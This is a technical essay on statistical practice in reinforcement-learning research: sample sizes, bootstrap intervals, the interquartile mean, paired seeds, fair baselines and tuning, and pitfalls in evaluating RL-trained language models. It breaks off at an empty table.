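It is better to compute a confidence interval for the difference between two methods' means than to check whether their separate intervals overlap, which is unreliable. Suppose both methods have ten runs and a standard deviation of 5, and their means differ by 5.5 points. Each method's 95% interval extends 3.6 points on either side of its mean, so the two intervals overlap. But the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/10) = 2.24, so the 95% interval for the difference is 5.5 ± 4.7, which excludes zero.

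### How many runs a given difference needs

Researchers can estimate the number of runs they need before the main experiment. Suppose that both methods have a standard deviation of σ and that the true difference between their means is Δ. With n runs per method, the standard error of the measured difference is

SE = σ · √(2/n)

A two-sided test finds a significant difference when the measured difference is more than z_α/2 standard errors from zero. At the 5% level, z_α/2 is 1.96. The measured difference varies around Δ, so if Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect it only about half the time. To detect it with probability 1 − β, which is the power of the test, Δ has to be another z_β standard errors higher:

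Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) · σ · √(2/n)

For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² · σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/Δ²

With σ = 5 points, the formula gives these numbers:

| True difference | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |
| 1 point | 393 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats σ as known, so it gives slightly too few runs for small experiments. For the 5-point difference, an exact calculation with the t-distribution gives 17 runs.

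A test with too few runs usually misses a small improvement and tends to overestimate any improvement it detects. If the true difference is 2 points, σ is 5 and each method has five runs, the test detects the difference less than 10% of the time. The measured difference typically has to exceed 7 points to count as significant, which is more than three times the true value. If journals and conferences favour significant results, published improvements will be too large on average, for much the same reason that the best checkpoint's score is too high.

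Colas and colleagues planned a comparison this way between two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. In a pilot study with five runs of each, the action-noise version averaged 3,523 (standard deviation 1,341) and the weight-noise version averaged 4,905 (standard deviation 990). The difference was not significant (Welch's test, p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs of each version had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and that ten runs would reduce the chance to 19%. Their calculation tests for a difference in one direction only, and the two-sided formula gives 12 runs instead of ten. With ten runs of each version, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

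The weak point of this method is the estimate of σ. A sample of five runs underestimates σ by about 6% on average, and an estimate 40% too low would not be unusual. In one example, an error that large reduces the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot study of at least 20 runs, followed by a comparison with more runs than the formula gives. This is impractical for most projects, since 20 pilot runs are more than most papers report in total. An alternative that requires fewer new runs is to take σ from earlier experiments with published results for every run.

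Agarwal and colleagues advise against judging results by whether p is below 0.05. A tiny improvement becomes significant with enough runs, and a non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal. They prefer to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval. The power calculation is still useful for planning because it gives the smallest difference an experiment is likely to detect.

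### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal curve. For n runs on one task, the procedure is:

1. Draw n scores at random from the observed ones, putting each score back before the next draw.
2. Compute the mean of the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting means as the 95% interval.

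The method treats the observed scores as the whole distribution, which fails when there are very few. With three runs, there are 27 equally likely draws, and one of them consists of the lowest score three times. Its probability is 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval starts at the lowest score and, for the same reason, ends at the highest. If scores fall above and below the true mean equally often, all three will be on the same side of it one time in four, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

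Agarwal and colleagues reduce the problem by combining tasks. Their stratified bootstrap resamples the runs separately for each game, then computes one overall score from all the games. Ten runs on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k give 260 scores.

Drawing smaller sets from the 100 runs of each of five algorithms also showed how much a typical paper's result depends on luck. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, averaged the scores for each game, and reported the median of the 26 averages. This median varied so much between the smaller sets that the published order of two algorithms, DER and OTR, was probably wrong.

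The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, while SPR's average lead over another algorithm, DrQ, was only 0.08. Detecting an artificial 25% improvement in SPR's scores took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

### The IQM and performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM) of the scores from all runs and games. With 260 scores, the IQM is the average of the middle 130, leaving out the lowest 65 and the highest 65. It had much narrower confidence intervals than the median, and detecting the same improvements with it took far fewer runs.

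The IQM also limits the influence of a single game because it drops extreme scores. Two methods scored more than 50 times the human level on the Atari game James Bond. In a mean over 55 games, that result alone adds about 0.9, nearly as much as matching human players on every other game would.

But it drops the worst scores too, and these may be real failures. Suppose that two methods each have eight runs on one task:

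| Method | Scores | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0, 0, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 50 in all eight runs | 50 | 50 |

D has the higher mean and C has the higher IQM, although C fails in a quarter of its runs. When 30% of runs fail, as with PPO on pendulum-swingup, failures make up only 10% of the middle half of runs, which the IQM averages. When the scores come from many games, the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards, may come mostly from the hardest games, so progress on those games may not change the IQM.

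Patterson and colleagues urge caution about discarding poor runs. Scientists who study rats in mazes sometimes exclude animals that perform badly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers have no similar reason to think a failed run is unusual for the method. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarks, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) prefer the mean to the IQM because someone who wants a method that works reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the worst results.

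The two measures suit different purposes. The interquartile mean (IQM) works well for detecting a typical improvement with few runs, but poorly for deciding whether a method is safe to use when each user will train only one agent. A paper can report both measures without any extra training.

A performance profile shows more than either number. For every possible score τ, it plots the share of runs that did better than τ, averaged over the tasks:

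F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (share of runs on task m with a score above τ)

In the example, all of D's runs score above 40 but none score above 55, while 75% of C's runs score above each of those thresholds. The two curves cross, so the better method depends on the score a user needs. Agarwal and colleagues found such a crossing between Rainbow and another algorithm, IQN, after 200 million frames. IQN had more runs above twice the human level, and Rainbow did better below that level.

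A profile that combines many tasks cannot show whether a low score came from a hard task or an unlucky run. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that a separate profile for each task would solve this, but their experiment would need more than 100 plots. Their percentile range reduces each task to one number but hides the shape of the distribution.

### Why recommendations range from 10 runs to more than 100

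Recommendations for the minimum number of runs differ greatly. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals were accurate from about ten runs per game and too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Jordan and colleagues conclude that, with fewer than 100 runs, researchers should not rely on the bootstrap for general benchmarks.

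Jordan and colleagues tested eight algorithms on 14 small, classic environments. They first ran each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment, so that they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew 1,000 smaller samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 runs, computed confidence intervals for all the algorithms, and checked how often at least one interval missed its true value, which should happen at most 5% of the time. Meeting that limit took 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the environments and scaled the scores. The intervals that met it with ten runs were too wide to separate the algorithms.

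Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers set different requirements for their intervals. Colas and colleagues compared two groups on a single task. Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval at a time, for a score that combined 26 games. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for eight algorithms to all be correct at once, so they divided the 5% error rate by 112, the number of algorithm-environment combinations, to get 0.045%. Each end of an interval then depends on about two of the 10,000 bootstrap samples. Such extreme values are hard to estimate from a few runs, so it is not surprising that they needed more.

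A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Jordan and colleagues found that identifying the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of runs per environment. This agrees with the power formula, in which the number of runs needed grows without limit as the difference between algorithms shrinks. Comparing fewer algorithms and using more environments made the task easier.

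That many runs would take too much compute on most benchmarks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues reported two to four hours per run on Atari 100k, so 100 runs on each of 26 games would take 5,200 to 10,400 GPU-hours per method. Jordan and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers make weaker claims about rankings and spend more effort on controlled experiments that show how an algorithm works.

Faster simulators make larger experiments possible for some tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark in which simulated robots have to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

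With three seeds, the bands around the learning curves overlapped for most of training and did not show how the methods ranked. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results, which a reader could not have known from those three runs alone.

Tomilin and colleagues consider the gain from using more than five seeds small on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. Whether the gain is small depends on the difference a researcher wants to detect. In theory, going from 5 to 20 seeds makes a t interval about 2.7 times narrower, which could reduce a half-width of 22% to about 8%. This matters little when one method scores twice as high as the other, but it can determine whether a 15% improvement is detected. With ten seeds, the half-width ranged from about 5% on the easiest task to about 30% on the hardest,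 so no single number of seeds suits the whole benchmark.

A fixed minimum such as five or ten runs is only a rough guide. Asking which differences the experiment could have detected is more useful. Three runs may be enough to support a claim that one method is several times better than another, but 20 may be too few to support a claim of a 2% improvement.

### Running both methods on the same seeds

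Researchers can sometimes get more information from the same number of runs by giving both methods the same seeds. They subtract the scores seed by seed and analyse the differences. If a seed that creates an easy starting situation raises both scores, subtraction removes the effect. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same seed. If both methods have the same standard deviation, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. The table repeats the calculation for a 2-point difference with σ = 5.

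| Correlation ρ | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0 | 99 |
| −0.3 | 128 |

Pairing thus helps when the correlation is positive and does harm when it is negative.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared versions of a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds. The economy had 100 households and a government agent that learned to set taxes. Results from runs with the same seed were strongly correlated, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. When the agent learned to balance output against inequality, the basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by −0.039. The paired 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

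The two versions differed only in one additional policy, a basic income. Sharma suggests that each seed led the agent toward one of a few broad tax policies, and that adding the basic income changed the details but not which policy it reached. Runs of two unrelated algorithms with the same seed may have much less in common. The algorithms may use the random numbers in a different order, and once they choose different actions, they encounter different situations.

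Reveron-Fonseca's results suggest that this can happen. The scores of the agents with and without memory had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the scores on a shared seed were unrelated, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that it takes 3 paired seeds to detect a gap of 20 points, 11 to detect 10 points and 43 to detect 5 points, which implies that the gap's standard deviation was about 11.6 points. Sharing training seeds therefore seems to have had almost no benefit, although testing both agents on the same maps did help.

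Pairing also has a small disadvantage that the variance formula does not include. Three pairs give only three differences from which to estimate the spread, so the multiplier is 4.303, compared with 2.776 for an unpaired comparison of the same six runs that assumes equal standard deviations. With three seeds, pairing narrows the average interval only if ρ is above about 0.5, but with ten seeds, ρ only needs to be slightly above 0.1.

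## What a fair baseline requires

Even after many runs, a researcher can credit a gain to the wrong part of a method. Suppose a researcher adds a novelty bonus to an agent and also replaces its neural network, and the new agent scores 100 points more than the baseline. More runs can confirm that the combination is better, but not that the bonus made it better. To credit a gain to one change, a researcher has to keep everything else equal or measure the effect of whatever else differs.

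| What differs from the baseline | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|
| A stronger underlying agent | The new bonus explores better |
| A different network | The bonus works, or fails, because of its formula |
| An easier version of the environment | The method can solve harder tasks |
| A longer training budget | The method reaches a higher level |
| More tuning | The method is better, not just better adjusted |
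| A more generous test procedure | The trained agent is more capable |
| Fewer runs | The method is more consistent |

The last row applies to plots that show the range from the worst run to the best. If scores are normally distributed, this range is about 2.3 standard deviations wide with 5 runs and 4.1 with 30, so the method with fewer runs looks steadier.

### Six ways to explore on one Atari agent

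Scores on Montezuma's Revenge had risen for years, but the papers reporting them used different learning algorithms, game settings and budgets. RND's best-known result used 1.97 billion frames, while an earlier pseudo-count method had used 100 million. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) removed most of these differences from a comparison of exploration methods.

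The researchers built every version on the same Rainbow agent, with the same learning settings. They trained for 200 million frames with "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time, and averaged five runs. The six versions differed in how they explored:

- ε-greedy exploration, with no bonus.
- NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and also has no bonus.
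- CTS and PixelCNN, two pseudo-count bonuses, named after the models that estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens.
- ICM.
- RND.

They tuned the four bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as earlier papers had done, then used the same settings on other games. The table gives average scores on the seven games that an earlier classification lists as hard to explore and having sparse rewards.

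| Game | ε-greedy | NoisyNets | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,435 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 4,340 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 3,025 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
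| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −15.7 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −1.8 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, all four bonuses beat ε-greedy exploration, but RND scored only slightly higher than the older CTS. On the other six games, no bonus had a clear advantage over ε-greedy, which was well ahead on Gravitar. The Private Eye averages are too unstable to rank the methods, since PixelCNN's average fell from 26,765 at 100 million frames to 12,211 at 200 million.

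The bonuses did no better than ε-greedy across the whole suite. Of 60 games, RND had a higher average than ε-greedy in 25, PixelCNN in 24, ICM in 22 and CTS in 18. Some of these differences are tiny, but a bonus that helped in general should beat ε-greedy in more than half the games. Some losses were also large, such as on Chopper Command, where RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578. NoisyNets, which did worse than every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, beat ε-greedy in 44 games.

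Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have produced agents that explore too much in other games, so the researchers retuned CTS and RND on five others, including Pong, Breakout and Seaquest. CTS improved on Seaquest, but neither method did better on easy games outside the tuning set. In both searches, the best bonus weight was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller one might have scored higher. RND already used that weight before retuning.

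Extending training to 1 billion frames raised scores on the easier games. On the hard ones, most scores levelled off or fell, and only RND gained on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers acknowledge that tuning for the longer budget would probably have helped.

### How far the Atari result reaches

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that recent progress on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from better agents than from better bonuses. Their main reasons are that the newer bonuses did not beat CTS on a shared agent and that every bonus scored higher on Rainbow than in its original paper at 200 million frames. But they did not run the same bonuses on an older agent under the same conditions, so their estimate of the agent's contribution relies on comparisons between papers that differ in other ways. A better agent is also not enough by itself, since Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration scored only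 780.

Tuning effort was unequal. The searches covered 54 combinations of settings for RND, 54 for ICM, 25 for PixelCNN and 8 for CTS, while ε-greedy and NoisyNets kept their standard settings. Most of this inequality strengthens the conclusion, because RND only matched CTS despite trying almost seven times as many combinations, and ε-greedy remained competitive without any tuning. The result for ICM is less certain because the best value found for one of its settings was the lowest one tried, so an even lower value might have worked better.

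Five runs are also few for Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards come in large jumps. And the study tested RND's bonus formula, not the complete published method. An earlier workshop version, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, says it left out techniques that the RND paper had found critical to the final score. The researchers expected these techniques to help other bonuses too, but did not test this.

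Rainbow may have made the bonuses redundant, because it replays some rare experiences more often than others. PPO has no replay memory, yet Chen and colleagues found no clear benefit on Atari from adding RND with a fixed weight to PPO. Rainbow's replay is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### An add-on mistaken for a better bonus

*An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) found that much of a new bonus's apparent advantage can come from an add-on. The study examined RIDE, which rewards an agent for actions that change its surroundings. RIDE also divides its bonus by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the state in the current episode, which discourages the agent from going back and forth. ICM and RND normally lack this division.

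The researchers tested all the bonuses with the same PPO agent on five grid-world tasks, with and without the division. The table gives the number of steps, in millions, needed to reach the best achievable average return.

| Task | RIDE with division | ICM without | ICM with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small rooms | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| Ten small rooms | 2.27 | over 20 | 1.68 |
| Seven large rooms | 4.00 | over 30 | over 30 |
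| Key corridor | 6.63 | 8.02 | 5.32 |
| Obstructed maze | 30.88 | 34.04 | 19.05 |

RIDE beats the usual form of ICM on all five tasks, but when both use the division, ICM is faster on three of them. The division also helps RND, which did not solve the obstructed maze in 50 million steps without it but needed 18.5 million with it, far fewer than RIDE.

The agent's network also affected the results. RND without the division solved three tasks when the agent chose actions and estimated future rewards with one shared convolutional network. It solved none when the agent used two separate, simpler networks and RND's own networks were also smaller. The agent's network was probably responsible, because RND still solved the same three tasks when only its own networks were smaller. Matching parameter counts would not have made the comparison fair, because the two agent designs already had almost the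 same number of parameters, 29,896 and 27,784.

Andres and colleagues ran each method only three times, so one failed run could keep the average below the target. RIDE with smaller bonus networks missed the target on two tasks, although two of its three runs learned each task. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence. The effect of the division is more convincing because it appeared with several bonuses.

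### Equal tuning effort

A paper may report the best of 50 settings for its own method and a default setting for the baseline. Suppose that the two methods are in fact equally good. The true scores of each method's possible settings vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the noise in testing a setting has a standard deviation of 6. The baseline's default is of average quality. By the formula used earlier for the best of several noisy checkpoints, the best of 50 settings will lead the average by

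2.25 × √(8² + 6²) = 22.5 points

Luck accounts for 8.1 points of this lead, and the other 14.4 are a real benefit of tuning. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the luck, but the 14.4 points remain until the researcher also tunes the baseline.

| Settings tried for the baseline | New method's expected lead in fresh runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 2.4 |
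| 50 | 0 |

Patterson and colleagues recommend trying at least the same number of settings for every method. If one method has a single hyperparameter and another has two, researchers could try six values for the first method and, for the second, the six combinations of three values of one hyperparameter and two of the other. With an automatic search, each method should get the same number of search rounds, training steps and runs.

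Trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method is not enough if the ranges are poorly chosen. Patterson and colleagues advise extending a range when the best value lies at its edge. A method's designers also know from experience which values to try, but they rarely know the baseline as well. For example, a DQN with default settings looked much worse than another agent on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, but improved greatly after retuning. Running the comparison on a task for which the baseline's designers have already tuned it can reduce this bias.

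Fresh runs after tuning give an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's score, but their confidence interval does not account for the uncertainty that a repeated search might select a different setting with a different score. Patterson and colleagues suggest estimating this uncertainty by resampling every setting's tuning runs many times and choosing a winner each time, which requires no further training.

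Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, object to reporting only tuned scores because those scores don't account for the effort spent on tuning. In their extreme example, every weight of an algorithm's policy is a hyperparameter. Tuning finds the solution, so the algorithm seems to perform perfectly without learning anything.

One proposal is that each algorithm come with a rule for setting its own hyperparameters, such as a distribution from which every run draws new values. An algorithm that works only with rarely drawn settings then gets a low average score. The score depends on the chosen distribution, and it underestimates the performance a user could get by tuning. It is more useful to someone who has to train an agent on a real system and cannot try many settings.

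### How many settings work

Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, measured how hard it is to tune four methods that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. For each method and task, they tried 64 combinations of the learning rate and a setting that controls how strongly the agent favours promising actions, with five seeds per combination. They calculated the share of combinations that reached at least 90% of the method's best success rate.

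| Task and method | Best setting | Average over settings | Share of settings near the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, QRL | 84% | 66% | 59% |
| Ant maze, CRL | 83% | 67% | 66% |
| Ant maze, GCIQL | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| Ant maze, GCIVL | 74% | 49% | 3% |
| Cube, QRL | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Cube, CRL | 28% | 12% | 8% |
| Cube, GCIQL | 77% | 53% | 28% |
| Cube, GCIVL | 91% | 70% | 56% |

In the ant maze, which a simulated four-legged robot has to navigate, QRL's best setting beats GCIQL's by 14 points. If a researcher tuned only QRL and gave GCIQL an average setting, QRL's lead would be 50 points. If the researcher tuned only GCIQL, GCIQL would appear to lead by 4 points. The pattern reverses on Cube, a task of moving blocks with a robot arm, where GCIQL and GCIVL perform better than QRL and are easier to tune. How sensitive a method is to its settings therefore depends on the task.

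Equal tuning effort still favours methods that are easy to tune. In the maze, a random sample of ten of the 64 combinations would include one of GCIQL's two near-best settings only 29% of the time, but would almost certainly include a near-best setting for QRL. Being easy to tune is a real advantage for a user who can run only ten trials, but comparing the best results each method can achieve requires a larger search.

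Each method's share of good settings is measured against its own best score. On a third task, a quarter of CRL's settings came within 80% of its best, but its best success rate was only 19%. The share also depends on the ranges searched and the stage of training. Töpperwien and colleagues trained in four stages and, after the first, started every setting from the same successful checkpoint, so their final results may make some settings look safer than they would be in a full run.

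### Older agents with new settings

The dispute over SimPLe and Rainbow shows that a baseline can receive a good deal of tuning and still be poorly tuned for the comparison. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* describes a search over 12 combinations of three Rainbow settings, with five agents for each. But the search trained agents only on Pong, for 1 million steps, while the main comparison covered 26 games at 100,000 steps. The search returned the values Rainbow already used for its long runs.

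One of these values made the agent collect 20,000 steps before it began to learn, which is 2% of a 1-million-step budget but 20% of a 100,000-step budget. All three selected values were also the highest in their ranges, so the ranges may have been too narrow.

Besides making updates more frequent, van Hasselt and colleagues changed only two learning settings for DER. The agent began learning after 1,600 steps, and each update used rewards from the next 20 steps instead of the next 3. The settings searched for SimPLe's baseline had included no more than 3 steps. DER's median score after 100,000 steps was roughly 25% above SimPLe's, and van Hasselt and colleagues expected more tuning to raise it further.

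Kielak found a similar problem with Episodic Backward Update (EBU), which learns from whole episodes, working back from the end. In its original paper, EBU beat standard DQN on 20 of the 25 games that Kielak later used. When Kielak let DQN update after every step instead of every fourth, EBU beat it on only 14.

These results show that much of the reported advantage depended on a weak baseline. They don't show that the newer ideas are useless, since tuning might improve SimPLe and EBU as well. Older designs can also improve through larger changes. BBF, which Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, later passed human level on Atari 100k. It belongs to the same broad family as Rainbow but has larger networks and several other changes.

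A very simple baseline, such as random play, can also show that a comparison is weak. The Rainbow baseline in the SimPLe paper scored 38.7 points on Kangaroo, while random play scored 42, so beating Rainbow on that game was little evidence of learning.

### Copied scores and rerun baselines

Copying a baseline's published score saves computation, and the baseline's designers had good reason to tune it well. But the score also depends on their code, game settings and test procedure. Kielak lists two sets of Rainbow scores at 100,000 steps, one copied from the SimPLe paper and one for the standard version. The copied scores are higher in 23 of 26 games. On Crazy Climber, the copied score is 12,558 and the standard version's is 2,254. The SimPLe search varied three settings but ended up with the standard value for each, so something else must explain most of the gap.

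Rerunning a baseline has its own risk, because the paper may omit a detail that affects the result. Patterson and colleagues repeated a comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained each method 30 times, where the original SAC paper had used five runs. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average was lower than the paper reported. Some examples in the published code began training with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention. Adding this phase brought the average close to the original result.

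They also found a possible error in the software around DDPG, which could treat an episode that ran out of time as one that had really ended. With settings tuned for HalfCheetah, DDPG did much better than in the SAC paper. Without the random phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The random phase helped both methods considerably, so giving it to only one would have distorted the comparison. These results come from a single task, so they are weak evidence of which method is better in general.

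A researcher can reasonably start by rerunning the baseline under the conditions of its original paper to check that it reaches roughly the published score, then move it to the new conditions and retune it. If rerunning is impossible, the researcher should mark the score as copied and list the known differences. Patterson and colleagues accept reused code when researchers trust the implementation and know that its performance is representative. The researchers must also be either making a simple change to that code or comparing complete systems.

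### Ablations for a bonus or shaping term

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what it contributes. Suppose that a new algorithm comes with a shaping term, and the researcher runs all four combinations:

| | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 40 | 65 |
| New algorithm | 45 | 70 |

A paper that compares only the new algorithm with shaping (70) to the old algorithm without it (40) reports a gain of 30 points, of which 5 come from the algorithm and 25 from the shaping term. If the old algorithm scored 75 with shaping, the new algorithm would help only when neither used shaping. Researchers can't tell which is the case unless they also test the baseline with the same shaping term.

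The basic ablation for an intrinsic bonus sets the bonus's weight to zero and leaves everything else in place, including any normalization of the task reward. Keeping the normalization matters because it produced most of normalized RND's gain in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Patterson and colleagues warn that the remaining settings may suit the agent only when it has the bonus, so the version without the bonus needs tuning too.

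Removing the bonus shows whether it helps, but not why. Replacing it with a random reward tests whether the information in the bonus matters, if the random reward is similar in size and changes at a similar rate. Mahankali and colleagues' random reward produced most of RND's average advantage over PPO on the games they selected, but little of it on Montezuma's Revenge. Only removing the bonus could not have revealed this difference.

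### When full equality costs too much

Many laboratories lack the compute to tune every baseline fully. For RND alone, testing 54 combinations with five runs each takes 270 runs, or 54 billion frames, before the main comparison begins. That is more than 28 years of play at normal speed.

Patterson and colleagues reply that researchers who lack the computation for an adequate experiment should ask a different question. They can use an environment that needs less computation, or compare one modified algorithm with its original instead of with ten others. They can also deliberately disadvantage the new method, for example by tuning it over 10 settings and the baseline over 50. If the new method still wins, unequal tuning cannot explain its lead, but if it loses, the result is inconclusive.

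A shared set-up can also be unfair to a method designed for a different set-up. RND originally ran on PPO, with techniques that the Atari study left out. The shared Rainbow settings were not neutral either, because the original Rainbow included NoisyNets. That may partly explain why NoisyNets did so well across the suite.

A fair comparison can therefore give each method its own settings, such as its learning rate, if researchers spend the same effort tuning each one. Researchers can also compare complete systems, each configured as its designers intended, under the same budget and test procedure. That comparison helps a user choose which system to run, but it doesn't show whether the winner's bonus caused its lead. To find that out, researchers need to test the bonus on a shared agent, preferably on more than one, since a bonus that helps PPO may add nothing to Rainbow.

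## Baselines and budgets in reinforcement learning of language models

RLVR makes a language model more likely to write answers that a program marks as correct. The usual baseline is the starting model, which is the same model before this training. It has no training budget of its own, but to test it researchers still have to choose the prompt, the sampling temperature (how random the choice of each token is), the maximum answer length and the number of attempts.

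Any of these choices can make the starting model look worse than it is, which inflates the apparent gain from training. This problem affects the trained model less because researchers often test it with the same prompt, answer format and length limit that they used in training.

### Prompts and answer formats

A grading program must find the final answer in a model's output before checking it. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), the starting model answered a question about running speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in an answer box, using a formatting command common in mathematics. A program that reads only the box marks the first answer wrong. On 500 questions from a science test, such a program measured a 30.6-point gain in accuracy from training, while a program that reads both forms measured a gain of 9.8 points on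 the same outputs.

Lyu repeated the comparison on multiple-choice tests in other subjects, using four 7-billion-parameter models that had trained on mathematics. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when the second program read the responses, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. When language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the share only from 82% to 79%.

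Format made almost no difference on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers, or for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe. Lyu generated the outputs and chose the grading program for each test, so the figures do not correct any published score.

In an essay on incorrect baseline evaluations, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) found that several papers reported scores for starting models well below the official ones, and that some trained models scored lower than a properly tested starting model. Better prompts, answer parsing, temperatures and length limits could have produced the reported gains without any training. Comparing scores from different papers is weaker evidence than retesting both models under the same settings, but a large gap between a paper's baseline and the official score is a good reason to retest.

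### Token limits

An answer that reaches the token limit before its conclusion counts as wrong. Suppose a starting model finishes 50% of its answers and a trained model finishes 80%, and 80% of each model's finished answers are right. The starting model scores 40% and the trained model scores 64%, a lead of 24 points, although the trained model's finished answers are no more accurate.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured this effect in 20 released models on physics and mathematics problems. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how many answers the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Yang then selected the problems on which training had helped at 4,000 tokens and scored the trained and starting models on separate answers, to avoid rewarding lucky ones. The trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models reached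 80% with 64,000 tokens, which shows that they could already solve most of these problems, although the comparison is uneven because the trained models didn't get the longer limit.

A tight token limit can also make the trained model look worse. Training made Open-Reasoner-Zero write longer answers, so the share it finished within about 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. Yang recommends testing both models at or above the limit used in training. This is the right rule for measuring reasoning ability, but for a user who needs short, cheap answers, finishing within a tight limit is an improvement.

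Some of the gains remained with longer limits. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits that their starting models rarely reached. In all sixteen, finished answers to physics problems became more accurate, which raised the score by an average of 3.2 points.

### Evaluation noise and the gains that survived

Many papers on reasoning report results on very small tests. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the 2023 AMC test has 40, so each is worth 2.5. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls the random choice of tokens, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds.

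The upper figure may describe a range rather than a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed 9.1 points, and none of the values for AIME or AMC in the paper's main results is above 9.0. But even a standard deviation of 5 points is large, because the difference between two single tests then has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The same model could easily score 7 points higher on a second test.

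Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests, running all models on the same hardware and software, and tuning the temperature for each model. Repeated tests make one trained model's score more precise, but they do not replace separate training runs.

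The researchers then retested published models under these conditions. All the models in the table started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. The AIME scores are averages over ten seeds, and the MATH-500 scores are averages over three.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
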